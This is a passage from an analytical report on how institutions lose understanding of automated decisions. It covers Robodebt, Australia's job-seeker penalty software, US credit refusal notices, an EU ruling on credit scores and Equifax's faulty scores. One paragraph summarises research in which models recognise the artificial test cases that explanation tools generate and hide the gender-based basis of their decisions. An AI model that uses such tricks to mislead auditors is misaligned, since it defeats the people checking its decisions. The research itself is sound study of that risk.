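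The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. She conceded she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply or told someone to do so. The commission did not accept everything the Royal Commission said about her. For example, it thought the January meeting was only meant to settle the scope of the investigation and that her silence there therefore misled nobody.

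It also found that the Ombudsman's staff had identified the legal problem themselves, so the office was not simply deceived. An appendix to their draft report of March 2017 accurately described the averaging process, identified its deficiencies and concluded that no statute authorized it. The published report omitted the appendix, for reasons that remain unexplained.

The report published in April instead included a letter from Finn Pratt, then head of DSS, saying that the scheme operated in line with the law. Pratt did not know about his department's 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". Both departments kept citing the report. A later minister's officials told him that the Ombudsman had endorsed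 the scheme's ability to calculate debts accurately, which the report had not done.

Much the same happened in 2019. The Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality, then removed the section after Leon objected in a letter that the legal position was "not uncertain". Within three weeks of that letter, government lawyers gave DHS draft advice that a woman suing over her debt had good prospects of success. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman.

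### Why the scheme ended in November 2019

A Ms Masterton filed that lawsuit in February 2019, and Deanna Amato filed a second in June. The two cases made the government address the question, but according to the Royal Commission, its lawyers still tried to avoid a court ruling on averaging. DHS recalculated Masterton's debt five days after she sued. It then took five months to prepare a request for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser.

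The opinion arrived on 24 September 2019 and concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October, and DSS received it on 7 November. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

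### Refunds and settlements

The government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It refunded this money, cancelled other debts and settled a class action. Services Australia, which succeeded DHS, reports in *New robodebt class action settlement* that group members received about A$112 million in 2022. SBS reported that this settlement did not account for the Royal Commission's later findings, and group members appealed.

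In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The settlement also includes up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, for a total of up to A$548.5 million (Federal Court of Australia, 2025). The court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Gordon Legal, the law firm the court appointed to administer the settlement, expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia. For people who chose an individual assessment, it expects payments to start in mid-2028.

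The scheme also failed to deliver its intended savings. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the government saved A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it up, for a net cost of A$565 million before the second settlement.

### Was this a loss of understanding?

Robodebt arguably does not belong in a study of lost understanding, because its method was easy to explain. Staff could reconstruct a debt from the tax data and predict who would receive a false one. DSS lawyers identified the legal problem before the launch, DHS's own figures showed that the results were usually wrong, and its lawyers found no error in Carney's reasoning. Some staff also knew that the scheme had no proper authority, which is a legal problem rather than a lack of understanding. The Royal Commission wrote of "dishonesty and collusion"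 aimed at hiding the scheme's lack of a legal foundation.

Others would reply that the people who could have stopped the scheme did not have this knowledge. The Cabinet committee approved a proposal that left out averaging. Pratt vouched for the scheme without knowing of his own department's advice, and Leon asked the right question but was given a wrong answer. DSS did not usually share legal advice with other departments unless they asked for it. Morrison defended himself similarly in a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, saying that he had followed departmental advice and that the advice was wrong. On this view, the institution could not justify its decisions, whatever some of its employees knew.

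The second reading is somewhat persuasive for the period before 2017. The scheme's designers had misread the law, and the Royal Commission accepted that Wilson did not know in 2015 that DHS would go ahead with averaging, although it also concluded that she had avoided asking too closely. The first reading fits much better after January 2017, because senior people's ignorance so often resulted from choices made by those below them, such as removing a document from a reply, giving an assurance without a proper basis, or leaving an advice in draft.

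In late 2018, Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at DSS, put together a folder containing a chronology and all the legal advice on Robodebt, including the Clayton Utz draft. She gave it to her branch manager, and it went no further. The knowledge was therefore in one place, not scattered as it was at Facebook, where the engineers each knew part of their system and apparently nobody knew all of it. When Masterton sued, government lawyers took only about seven weeks to advise that she would probably win, which would not have been possible if the organization had really lost its understanding.

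In the Robodebt case, some officials had the necessary knowledge, but the colleagues who needed it often could not get it. It is therefore fair to say that the institution could not justify its decisions. Better documentation would not have solved the problem, because the Robodebt officials already had the documents. That remedy suits a later Australian benefits system whose rules officials could not trace to the law.

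### What an overseer could have checked

The Ombudsman's investigation relied heavily on asking the two departments what advice they had and whether they considered the scheme lawful, which works only if agencies answer honestly. Their evidence also conflicted, since DHS mentioned new legislation in its brief and DSS did not mention it in its reply. The Royal Commission said that an Ombudsman who receives such plainly incomplete information may need to use his legal powers to compel answers and documents.

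He could also have recalculated a few debts from people's payslips, which would not have required help from the department's lawyers. If 95 percent of averaged debts were wrong, as DHS's 2014 analysis suggested, the chance that three debts chosen at random would all be correct was 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000, so a handful of cases would have been enough to show that the method did not work.

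The tribunal was another independent source, but the Ombudsman seems not to have known about its decisions against averaging, which DHS did not want to publicize. A list of those decisions, with the number of appeals, would have shown that the department kept losing on the same point and did not contest the decisions. Front-line staff such as Taylor could have explained what the process left out.

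Parliament and the government have since tried to make some of this easier. Kyrou explains that legislation for a new tribunal requires it to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and lets it compel an agency to attend a hearing. The tribunal's president must also report systemic problems to ministers. A bill described in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues* would give agencies a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. This duty should help with slow or careless agencies, but it may not deter an official who is prepared to mislead an investigation. It also would not have stopped the Ombudsman's office from leaving out the March 2017 appendix, which his staff wrote despite the missing information.

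## A benefits system whose rules could not be traced to law

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes job seekers who miss appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. It began in July 2018, while Robodebt was still running, and it is the system that kept cancelling payments automatically after the law changed from "must" to "may". Some officials behind Robodebt had legal advice that explained what was wrong with it, but the officials who ran the framework often could not tell whether its decisions followed the law, because nobody had recorded how the law was translated into code.

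The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and runs the main computer system. Services Australia pays the benefits, and its officials judge people's excuses for the most serious failures. Contractors called employment services providers set most of the tasks and report the ones that people miss.

A job seeker starts in the Green Zone. If she misses a task without a valid reason, she receives a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether she can meet her requirements. If it decides that she can, she enters the Penalty Zone, which she can leave after three months without a failure. She loses one week's payment for her first failure there without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for her second. After a third, the system cancels her payment, and she has to wait four weeks and reapply.

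DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the framework. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports that in the last quarter of 2024, about 641,000 people had requirements to meet each month, and about 195,000 had a payment suspended during the quarter.

### From a clause of law to code

A clause of law becomes code in stages. Officials write a policy guide that tells staff how to apply the clause. Analysts then break the policy into business rules, and programmers write code for each rule. The meaning can change at any stage. In Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), a legal expert gives the example of a law that requires payment at the earliest reasonable date, where the policy guide says "generally".

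Writing a business rule also involves choices that the policy leaves open. For example, refugees are exempt from penalties when they first arrive in Australia. The business rule sets the exemption at 365 days, and the system calculates it from an activity or exemption code on the person's record. If that code were missing, the system could penalize a refugee even though the policy and the business rule were both correct.

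The table shows how the rule for cancelling a payment after a third failure in the Penalty Zone passes through these stages. It is based on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation. The Ombudsman described what the system did but did not publish the text of the business rule or the tests, so the rows for those are paraphrases. The last column is inferred from the new law.

| Stage | Before April 2022 | Response to the new law | What the new law called for |
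|---|---|---|---|
| Act, section 42AF(2) | The department's secretary "must" cancel if there is no reasonable excuse | Parliament changed "must" to "may" | |
| Legal instrument made under the Act | Detailed rules on persistent failures | Updated | |
| Policy | An official decides whether the excuse is reasonable | None | Guidance on when cancellation is appropriate |
| Business rule | If an official records a third failure without a reasonable excuse, cancel | None | Keep paying until an official decides to cancel and records why |
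| Code | Recording the failure triggers the cancellation | None | A step that waits for the official's decision |
| Test | A third failure without an excuse leads to cancellation | None | A case with no excuse in which the payment continues |

The legal instrument was updated, but the business rule and the code were not. DEWR had no register linking these rows. With one, anyone who looked up section 42AF(2) could have found the business rule and the code that depended on it. Instead, the update relied on somebody remembering the connection.

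### How the code missed a change in the law

The amendment took effect on 8 April 2022. The government's explanatory document said the secretary could now choose not to penalize someone if the penalty would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate. For instance, a job seeker might miss a morning appointment but attend later the same day.

DEWR had not expected to change anything, and told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to bring the law closer to existing practice. Its policy team knew that cancellations were automatic and assumed that the department's lawyers knew this too. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied, and did not consider how it would affect automated cancellations. The knowledge needed to spot the problem was therefore split between the two teams.

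Services Australia came close to finding the problem before the bill reached Parliament. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" that they meet. They discussed the bill four days later, and DEWR repeated that the aim was to support existing processes. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had considered the effect on automatic cancellations.

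After the law took effect, neither agency's routine checks were likely to reveal the error. DEWR tested whether the code matched the business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that it also tested the code against the law. Services Australia had a system for checking whether legislation supported its decisions, but that system relied on the assumption that legislation supported automatic cancellation. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, about 17 months after the change, while advising DEWR on something else.

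DEWR then took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July, but did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act. The first 17 months show an organization that did not understand its own decisions. The months after March 2024 look more like Robodebt, because by then DEWR had a written warning and the cancellations continued.

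### What Deloitte's reviewers found

DEWR commissioned the review in December 2024. Deloitte studied documents, interviewed DEWR staff and drew process maps to compare the intended design with what happened in practice. Its technical reviewers read code and traced rules from the law to the code and from the code back to the law. They had limited time with the system, so they concentrated on the core processing component and left out the user interface and the connections to other systems.

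DEWR gave the reviewers a catalogue of more than 370 business rules, many of which had no consistent link to a law or policy. The catalogue mixed rules about people with technical rules for the system. It included both the exemption for refugees and a rule that a negative number means a message to Services Australia failed and must be resent. The resending rule needs no legal authority of its own, but a rule that can cause someone to lose a payment does. Mixing the two kinds makes it harder to notice when that authority is missing.

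The reviewers compared 368 of the rules with the code. They rated 83 as "fully met", meaning each had a clear basis in law or policy and the code carried it out as specified. Another 192 were partially met and 62 were not met. The reviewers could not tell whether the system applied the remaining 31 at all. A rule could also fall short because nobody had documented its basis, so these results do not mean that three quarters of the decisions were wrong. Deloitte warned that this missing documentation also made the comparison partly subjective.

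Technical and policy staff both confirmed that no document or diagram showed the whole path from the law to the code. The system had a rules engine, which keeps rules separate from the rest of the program so that staff can change them easily. But programmers often hard-coded rules instead, writing them directly into the program. If a programmer writes "91 days" into five parts of a program, anyone updating the period later has to find all five. Programmers also made emergency fixes without recording how they related to the law. Automated tests covered between 13 and 52 percent of the lines of code in each of the six parts of the core component that Deloitte measured.

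All three abilities that make up institutional comprehension suffered. Some staff told the reviewers that nobody could predict the full effect of a patch. Staff had to reverse engineer individual decisions to reconstruct them. Justifying decisions was even harder. An internal document listed 41 key decisions, of which a computer made 30 entirely and strongly influenced another seven. The reviewers received no records of the human decisions that the law required.

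Despite that last finding, some records of human judgement may exist outside the department. Deloitte interviewed staff at DEWR, not at Services Australia. According to the Ombudsman, Services Australia officials did consider people's excuses and enter the results. But those officials did not go on to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, so there was no decision to record for that step.

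DEWR staff often referred the reviewers to documents describing human checks that were supposed to happen before a penalty, but the system did not work that way. As late as May 2025, senior officials responsible for the system were unaware of problems that DEWR's secretary had already acknowledged in public. Their ignorance seems real, since they had little reason to conceal what was already public, and it is the strongest evidence that the department had lost track of its system.

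DEWR seems to have lost its understanding of the code gradually, through years of undocumented changes, but it may never have had a full account of how the code related to the law. Deloitte traced most of the problems to the original 2018 design and found no sign that a complete map had existed at launch. Individual technical staff still knew some of how the system worked, but the department risked losing that knowledge if they resigned.

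### Three defects and a failed pause

DEWR reported three defects that its own checks had found between July 2023 and May 2024. Deloitte thought "defect" was imprecise, because most of the trouble came from the software following rules that people had translated badly when they built the system.

The largest problem, reported in July 2023, kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. DEWR estimated that it affected 1,165 people. Suppose a job seeker enters the zone on 1 March and meets all her requirements. She should leave after 91 days, on 31 May. If the system still has her in the Penalty Zone when she misses an appointment on 10 June, she can lose a week's payment instead of receiving the demerit she would have received in the Green Zone.

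There were two errors, and the accounts of them conflict. Deloitte wrote that both had existed since July 2018 and went undetected for over five years. But the Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020, more than three years before the department repaired it. The other followed policy changes in December 2020, and DEWR identified it in June 2021. DEWR repaired the errors in August and September 2023, after assurance staff found that people were receiving wrongful penalties.

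The repair then caused a new error. When an official removed a demerit that had helped put someone in the Penalty Zone, the system sometimes kept that person there. It imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people before DEWR noticed in February 2024. Deloitte found no evidence that the technical staff could have foreseen this. Like Knight's engineers, they could not predict how the system would behave after their repair.

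In May 2024 DEWR found that the system had been moving people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements. In some cases an official had already removed the fifth demerit, so the assessment was no longer needed. The error affected 88 people and dated back to the launch almost six years earlier. It bypassed a safeguard for people who are ill, for example, or whose circumstances make the tasks unrealistic.

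DEWR had no routine for finding errors like these. It made about 9,000 non-compliance decisions a day, but one interviewee said staff noticed problems "when one record looks odd". The department recorded complaints without searching them for patterns. Staff could easily have looked for the overlong penalties by listing everyone who had spent more than 91 days in the Penalty Zone and checking whether each had a legitimate extension. The system did not do this automatically.

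DEWR also had trouble stopping the system from cancelling payments. On 24 September 2024 it paused another type of cancellation, for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The system had been counting the 28 days from the notice of the original failure instead of from the notice to reconnect, so people had two fewer days to reconnect. Despite the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

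### How many people were affected

Published figures range from 45 to more than 80,000 because they measure different things. When DEWR paused more penalties in March 2025, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy body, said the failures behind those pauses had affected over 10,000 people, far more than DEWR's count for the three defects (ACOSS, 2025). The largest figure, from the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), covers every cancellation under the reconnection rules in one year before the pause.

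| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,326 people | The three defects (1,165 + 73 + 88) | July 2018 to June 2024 |
| 964 people | Cancellations for persistent failures without the judgement that the law required | April 2022 to July 2024 |
| 45 people | Reconnection cancellations that went ahead despite the pause | October to December 2024 |
| Over 10,000 people | Failures behind the additional pauses, according to ACOSS | Announced in March 2025 |
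| Over 80,000 payments | All reconnection cancellations, lawful or not | One year before the pause |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because the same person may appear in several rows and nobody has found that all 80,000 cancellations were unlawful. At 80,000 a year, DEWR would have cancelled about 20,000 payments in a normal quarter, so the failed pause still prevented nearly all of them.

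Deloitte calculated that the detected error rate was below 0.01 percent. It compared this with error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing and concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. Deloitte appears to have divided the 1,326 people by the sum of the monthly caseloads over five years (640,000 × 60, or 38.4 million), which gives about 0.003 percent.

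This is a poor measure of how well the system decided penalties. Someone who stayed in the system for five years counts 60 times in the denominator, including months when no penalty was in question. The calculation also includes only the errors DEWR had found, although Deloitte itself concluded that others probably remained. For the persistent-failure cancellations, a better denominator is the number of people whose payments the system cancelled in that way. None of those 964 people received the consideration the law required, so by this measure the error rate was 100 percent.

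### Errors in Deloitte's report

Deloitte replaced its July 2025 report in September because some citations and reference list entries were wrong. It also corrected its summary of the Amato case, the lawsuit that helped to end Robodebt. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings.

Press reports linked the errors to generative AI. False references are a typical fault of language models, but the corrected report does not say what caused the errors. It discloses that the reviewers used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on DEWR's own cloud service, to help check whether the code matched the requirements.

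The main facts of the case can be confirmed without Deloitte's footnotes. The Ombudsman investigated the unlawful cancellations separately, and DEWR supplied the numbers of people affected and accepted his recommendations. The comparison of business rules with code is harder to confirm. It is the part of the review for which Deloitte disclosed using AI, and the corrected report contains two sets of results for the same 368 rules.

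| Rating | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 80 |
| Partially met | 192 | 255 |
| Not met | 62 | 28 |
| No evidence or no code information | 31 | 5 |

The appendix figures are sums of its results for each type of rule. In both sets of figures, fewer than a quarter of the rules are rated as fully met, so the general conclusion holds. But one set has fewer than half as many rules rated as not met as the other. This may be partly because rules with little evidence were treated differently, though Deloitte does not explain the difference. In the appendix, the reviewers tied only seven rules directly to legislation, and the code fully met six of them. Most of the shortfall was in rules about business processes and the system's internal logic.

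An auditor's conclusions need to be traceable too. Outsiders could check Deloitte's public citations, some of which turned out to be wrong, but they cannot check the internal documents, anonymous interviews and code that support most of the findings. Deloitte called one of its two reports a "Statement of Assurance", but noted that its work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards. DEWR could test the rule comparison with little effort by asking a second reviewer to rate a random sample without seeing Deloitte's ratings.

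### The restart in October 2026

DEWR accepted the recommendations in the Ombudsman's August 2025 report. That December, it also accepted the recommendations addressed to it in his second report (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report*, 2025). By October 2025 some people had received back pay or compensation, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. The Shepparton News reported that many recipients had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting compensation claims from the people most likely to be eligible.

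In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, promised not to resume penalties until he was satisfied that the decisions and the software would comply with the law. On 26 October, DEWR resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. It said it was still testing, mapping and documenting every process that might affect a person's payment.

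The Antipoverty Centre and four other organizations objected that DEWR had left important questions unanswered. All five belong to a group the department set up to advise it on the framework. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reported that welfare groups had urged the government to abandon the restart, warning that people could be left without money for food or rent.

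The 2022 amendments also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in digital employment services. DEWR had still not issued the framework because it wanted to keep it consistent with the government's wider response to the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have issued it anyway and revised it later if necessary. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

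Cancellations for persistent failures, the kind affected by the change from "must" to "may", remain paused. Duggan expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The government has promised that officials will take part in key decisions and use discretion where the law requires it. The software has not allowed for that discretion since April 2022.

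## Credit scores and the reasons lenders give for refusals

Australia's employment department ran its penalty system for years without having to say where each rule came from. US lenders have to explain themselves more often, because the law requires them to send every applicant they refuse a statement of specific reasons, called an adverse action notice. Sending these notices doesn't show that a lender understands its own decisions. Software can choose the reasons as well as make the decision, so a lender can send out millions of notices without anyone on its staff understanding them.

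### From credit file to refusal letter

Banks, card companies and debt collectors report accounts to a credit bureau, which keeps a file on each borrower. The bureau's software turns the file into attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit applications in the past month. A scoring model, often designed by another company such as FICO, converts the attributes into a score. The lender compares the score with its cut-off and may apply its own rules, for instance about income. If it refuses credit, it picks the reasons to give and sends the applicant a notice.

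Each participant usually understands only part of this chain:

| Participant | Can usually explain | Usually cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | What the file contains and how it calculated the attributes | Why the lender chose its cut-off |
| Designer of the score | Why a factor carries the weight it does | Whether the data about this applicant are correct |
| Lender | Its cut-off and its own rules | The inner workings of a score it bought |
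| Applicant | Whether the facts in her file are true | How anyone used them |

US law partly recognizes this division. According to a compliance text reposted by RegAlert, a lender that relied on a credit report must tell the applicant that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The lender therefore has to explain the refusal, even though it may know less than the bureau or the score's designer about why the applicant got that score.

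### The US duty to give specific reasons

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. *Reg B Adverse Action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, quotes that rule.

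The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to tell her so in the notice, even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

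The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an applicant passes the automated scoring and a loan officer then turns her down, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses her after further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. These factors can differ from the reasons for the refusal. For example, an applicant's short credit history might slightly lower her score, but the lender refuses her because her income is too small. The CFPB states that listing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to disclose the reasons for the refusal.

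The duty has a large gap, however, because a lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time. In the terms used here, the notice contains part of a reconstruction, but the lender does not have to justify the factor or predict what would have changed the result.

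In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific, accurate reasons for refusals, even if their technology made the reasons hard to identify. Its second circular on such lenders, CFPB (2023), dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB concluded that lenders could not just tick the nearest item if it did not accurately describe why they had refused.

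Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to a National Consumer Law Center article for lawyers who want to keep using the documents in consumer lawsuits (NCLC, 2025). According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if necessary.

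The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the duty to give specific reasons never had an exception for complex models. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* shows that the sample forms were still part of the regulation in August 2026. A lender might again argue that complexity excuses it, since the circular rejecting that argument can no longer be cited against it. But the lender would have to explain how it can accurately describe the factors it scored without knowing which ones mattered.

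### Calculating the reasons for a points-based score

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. To find the main reason for a refusal, the lender works out how many points the applicant lost on each factor. These losses must be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which factor is the main reason.

Suppose a lender's scorecard has two factors, length of credit history and payment record, and the lender requires a total of 95 points. An applicant scores 40 for the length of her credit history and 30 for her payment record. Her total is 70, so the lender refuses her.

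| Factor | Her points | Average | Points below average | Maximum | Points below maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: length of history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| B: payment record | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |

Her payment record is the main reason when she is compared with the average, because she scored 25 points below average on it and only 10 below on length of history. Her short history is the main reason when she is compared with the maximum, because she fell 60 points short on history and 30 on payment record. Both calculations are correct, but comparing applicants with the maximum tends to pick factors with a high maximum that few people reach. Even an applicant with exactly average points would be 50 short of the maximum on history and only 5 short on payment record, so a lender using this baseline would tell a great many people that their history was too short.

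Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing which reasons to give. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods, one using the average for all applicants and the other using the average for applicants who only just passed. It also accepts any method that produces substantially similar results. Neither example uses the maximum, which here reverses the ranking given by the overall average.

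The two acceptable averages can also produce different main reasons. Suppose that applicants who only just passed averaged 57 points on A and 40 on B. Compared with them, the refused applicant is 17 points short on A and 10 short on B, so the main reason is now her short history. The lender could properly give either factor as the main reason, depending on which average it used. It can list both here, but with twenty factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of average would determine which ones she was told about.

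The baseline also affects how useful the reason is. If the applicant raised her payment record to the overall average of 55, her total would be 95 and she would pass. Raising the length of her history to the average would bring her total to only 80. A lender that understands its scorecard should be able to tell her this and know which baseline its software uses. If nobody on its staff knows the baseline, the lender can't explain what its reasons mean.

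### Why methods for complex models disagree

On a scorecard, each factor adds its own points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor can depend on others, so there may be no single correct way to calculate how much each contributed to a refusal.

Take a model that starts everyone at 100 points. It deducts 40 if an applicant has both a high card balance and a new job, but nothing if she has only one of these. It also deducts 25 for many recent credit applications. An applicant with all three problems gets 100 − 40 − 25 = 35. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate how much each problem cost her:

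| Factor | Points she gains if only this problem is fixed | Points a perfect applicant loses if only this problem is added | Average over every order of adding the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card balance | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| New job | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Many recent applications | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the first column, the balance and the job are the main reasons and the recent applications come last. In the other two columns, the recent applications come first. The third column gives Shapley values, which average each reason's effect over the different orders in which the reasons can be added. If the balance is added before the job, the balance has no effect and the job lowers her score by 40 points. In the opposite order, the balance lowers it by 40 and the job has no effect, so each averages 20. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the 65 points she lost. But an applicant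 who wants to know what to fix would learn more from the first column, since paying off her card would raise her score by 40 points.

The software that lenders can use for this involves similar choices. A popular program called SHAP estimates Shapley values and needs a baseline, so it has the same problem as the scorecard. Another, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the results. Its answer can depend on how much the altered versions differ from the real applicant. Both programs may also test combinations that hardly exist in real life, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, which nobody trained the model to score sensibly.

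In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues ran six explanation methods on four datasets, one of them about German credit applicants, and found that the methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations and often relied on habit, such as trusting a method they already liked.

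A more serious problem is that an explanation program can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how the model treats real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building models that recognized the artificial cases these programs create. In the German credit data, one such model decided real cases by gender but switched to a harmless factor for the artificial ones. The explanations then often pointed to that factor. A lender is unlikely to build such a model by accident.

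A clear, well-written reason for a refusal is weak evidence that the lender understands its model, because the software would produce an equally fluent sentence from a bad calculation, and the employee who signs the letter may be unable to tell the difference. It would be better evidence if staff correctly predicted roughly what score the applicant would get with a lower card balance.

Lenders could avoid part of the problem by using simpler scores. If a lender published a short scorecard in full, an applicant could work out her own total and see what would change it. The choice of baseline would still affect which factor the lender called the main reason, but that choice would matter less to an applicant who could see all the numbers. Simpler scores might predict repayment less accurately, and applicants might learn to improve their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Any loss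 of accuracy would depend on the lender's data, and a lender could measure it by testing both scores on its past loans.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

European law gives people a right to more than a list of factors. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, describes what happened when she asked why.

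CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to give her this information. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more. It had already given her a score and said it had calculated the score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

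In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the firm gave her nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the firm had done enough. She then took the city to court.

The Vienna court noticed that the score the firm had disclosed to CK suggested very good credit, even though the assessment had led the phone company to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should hand over the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

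The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The firm must give her this explanation even if the calculation is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. For the scorecard above, this would mean telling the applicant that she would have passed with 25 more points for her payment record.

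This requires a prediction, which US notices do not have to contain. If the Vienna court confirms that the actual assessment differed from the result the firm gave CK, the firm must also explain why. The duty falls on the credit firm, although the phone company made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice had already held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

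The EU court also ruled that a firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the EU court held that such a blanket rule is not allowed.

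An explanation short enough for CK to understand may be too short for her to verify, and the expert's list was designed for verification. The arrangement addresses this by letting an official see the formula and check that the short explanation matches it, which works only if the official has the skill to do so.

The judgment does not establish whether the firm was unable or unwilling to explain its decision. Its reliance on trade secrecy suggests that it had an explanation and withheld it, but secrecy does not account for the good score. The firm may have used one calculation for the phone company and another to answer CK, in which case someone there presumably knew about both. Or the staff who answered her may not have known how the phone company's assessment worked, because that knowledge was scattered or missing.

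Enforcing the 2019 ruling might have shown which it was, but the city accepted the firm's existing answer. A judge could still find out by inspecting the calculation in private. A single case also doesn't show how common either condition is. Finding that out would require sending the same request to many firms.

### Equifax's three weeks of wrong scores

The reasons in a refusal notice can match the calculation and still be wrong about the applicant. This probably happened to many Americans in the spring of 2022, when Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, sent lenders incorrect scores.

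On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found that the company had put "test code" on the live server. As a result, some models calculated attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax (2022) described the server as a legacy system that it was about to move to its new cloud service.

The order does not give the fixed date, but suppose it was March 2020. A woman who got her first credit card in March 2012 and applied for a mortgage in March 2022 had a ten-year credit history, but the server would have counted only eight years. A late payment from March 2019 would have looked one year old instead of three. Both errors would normally lower her score. Other people's scores could rise, for example if the server left out their latest applications for credit.

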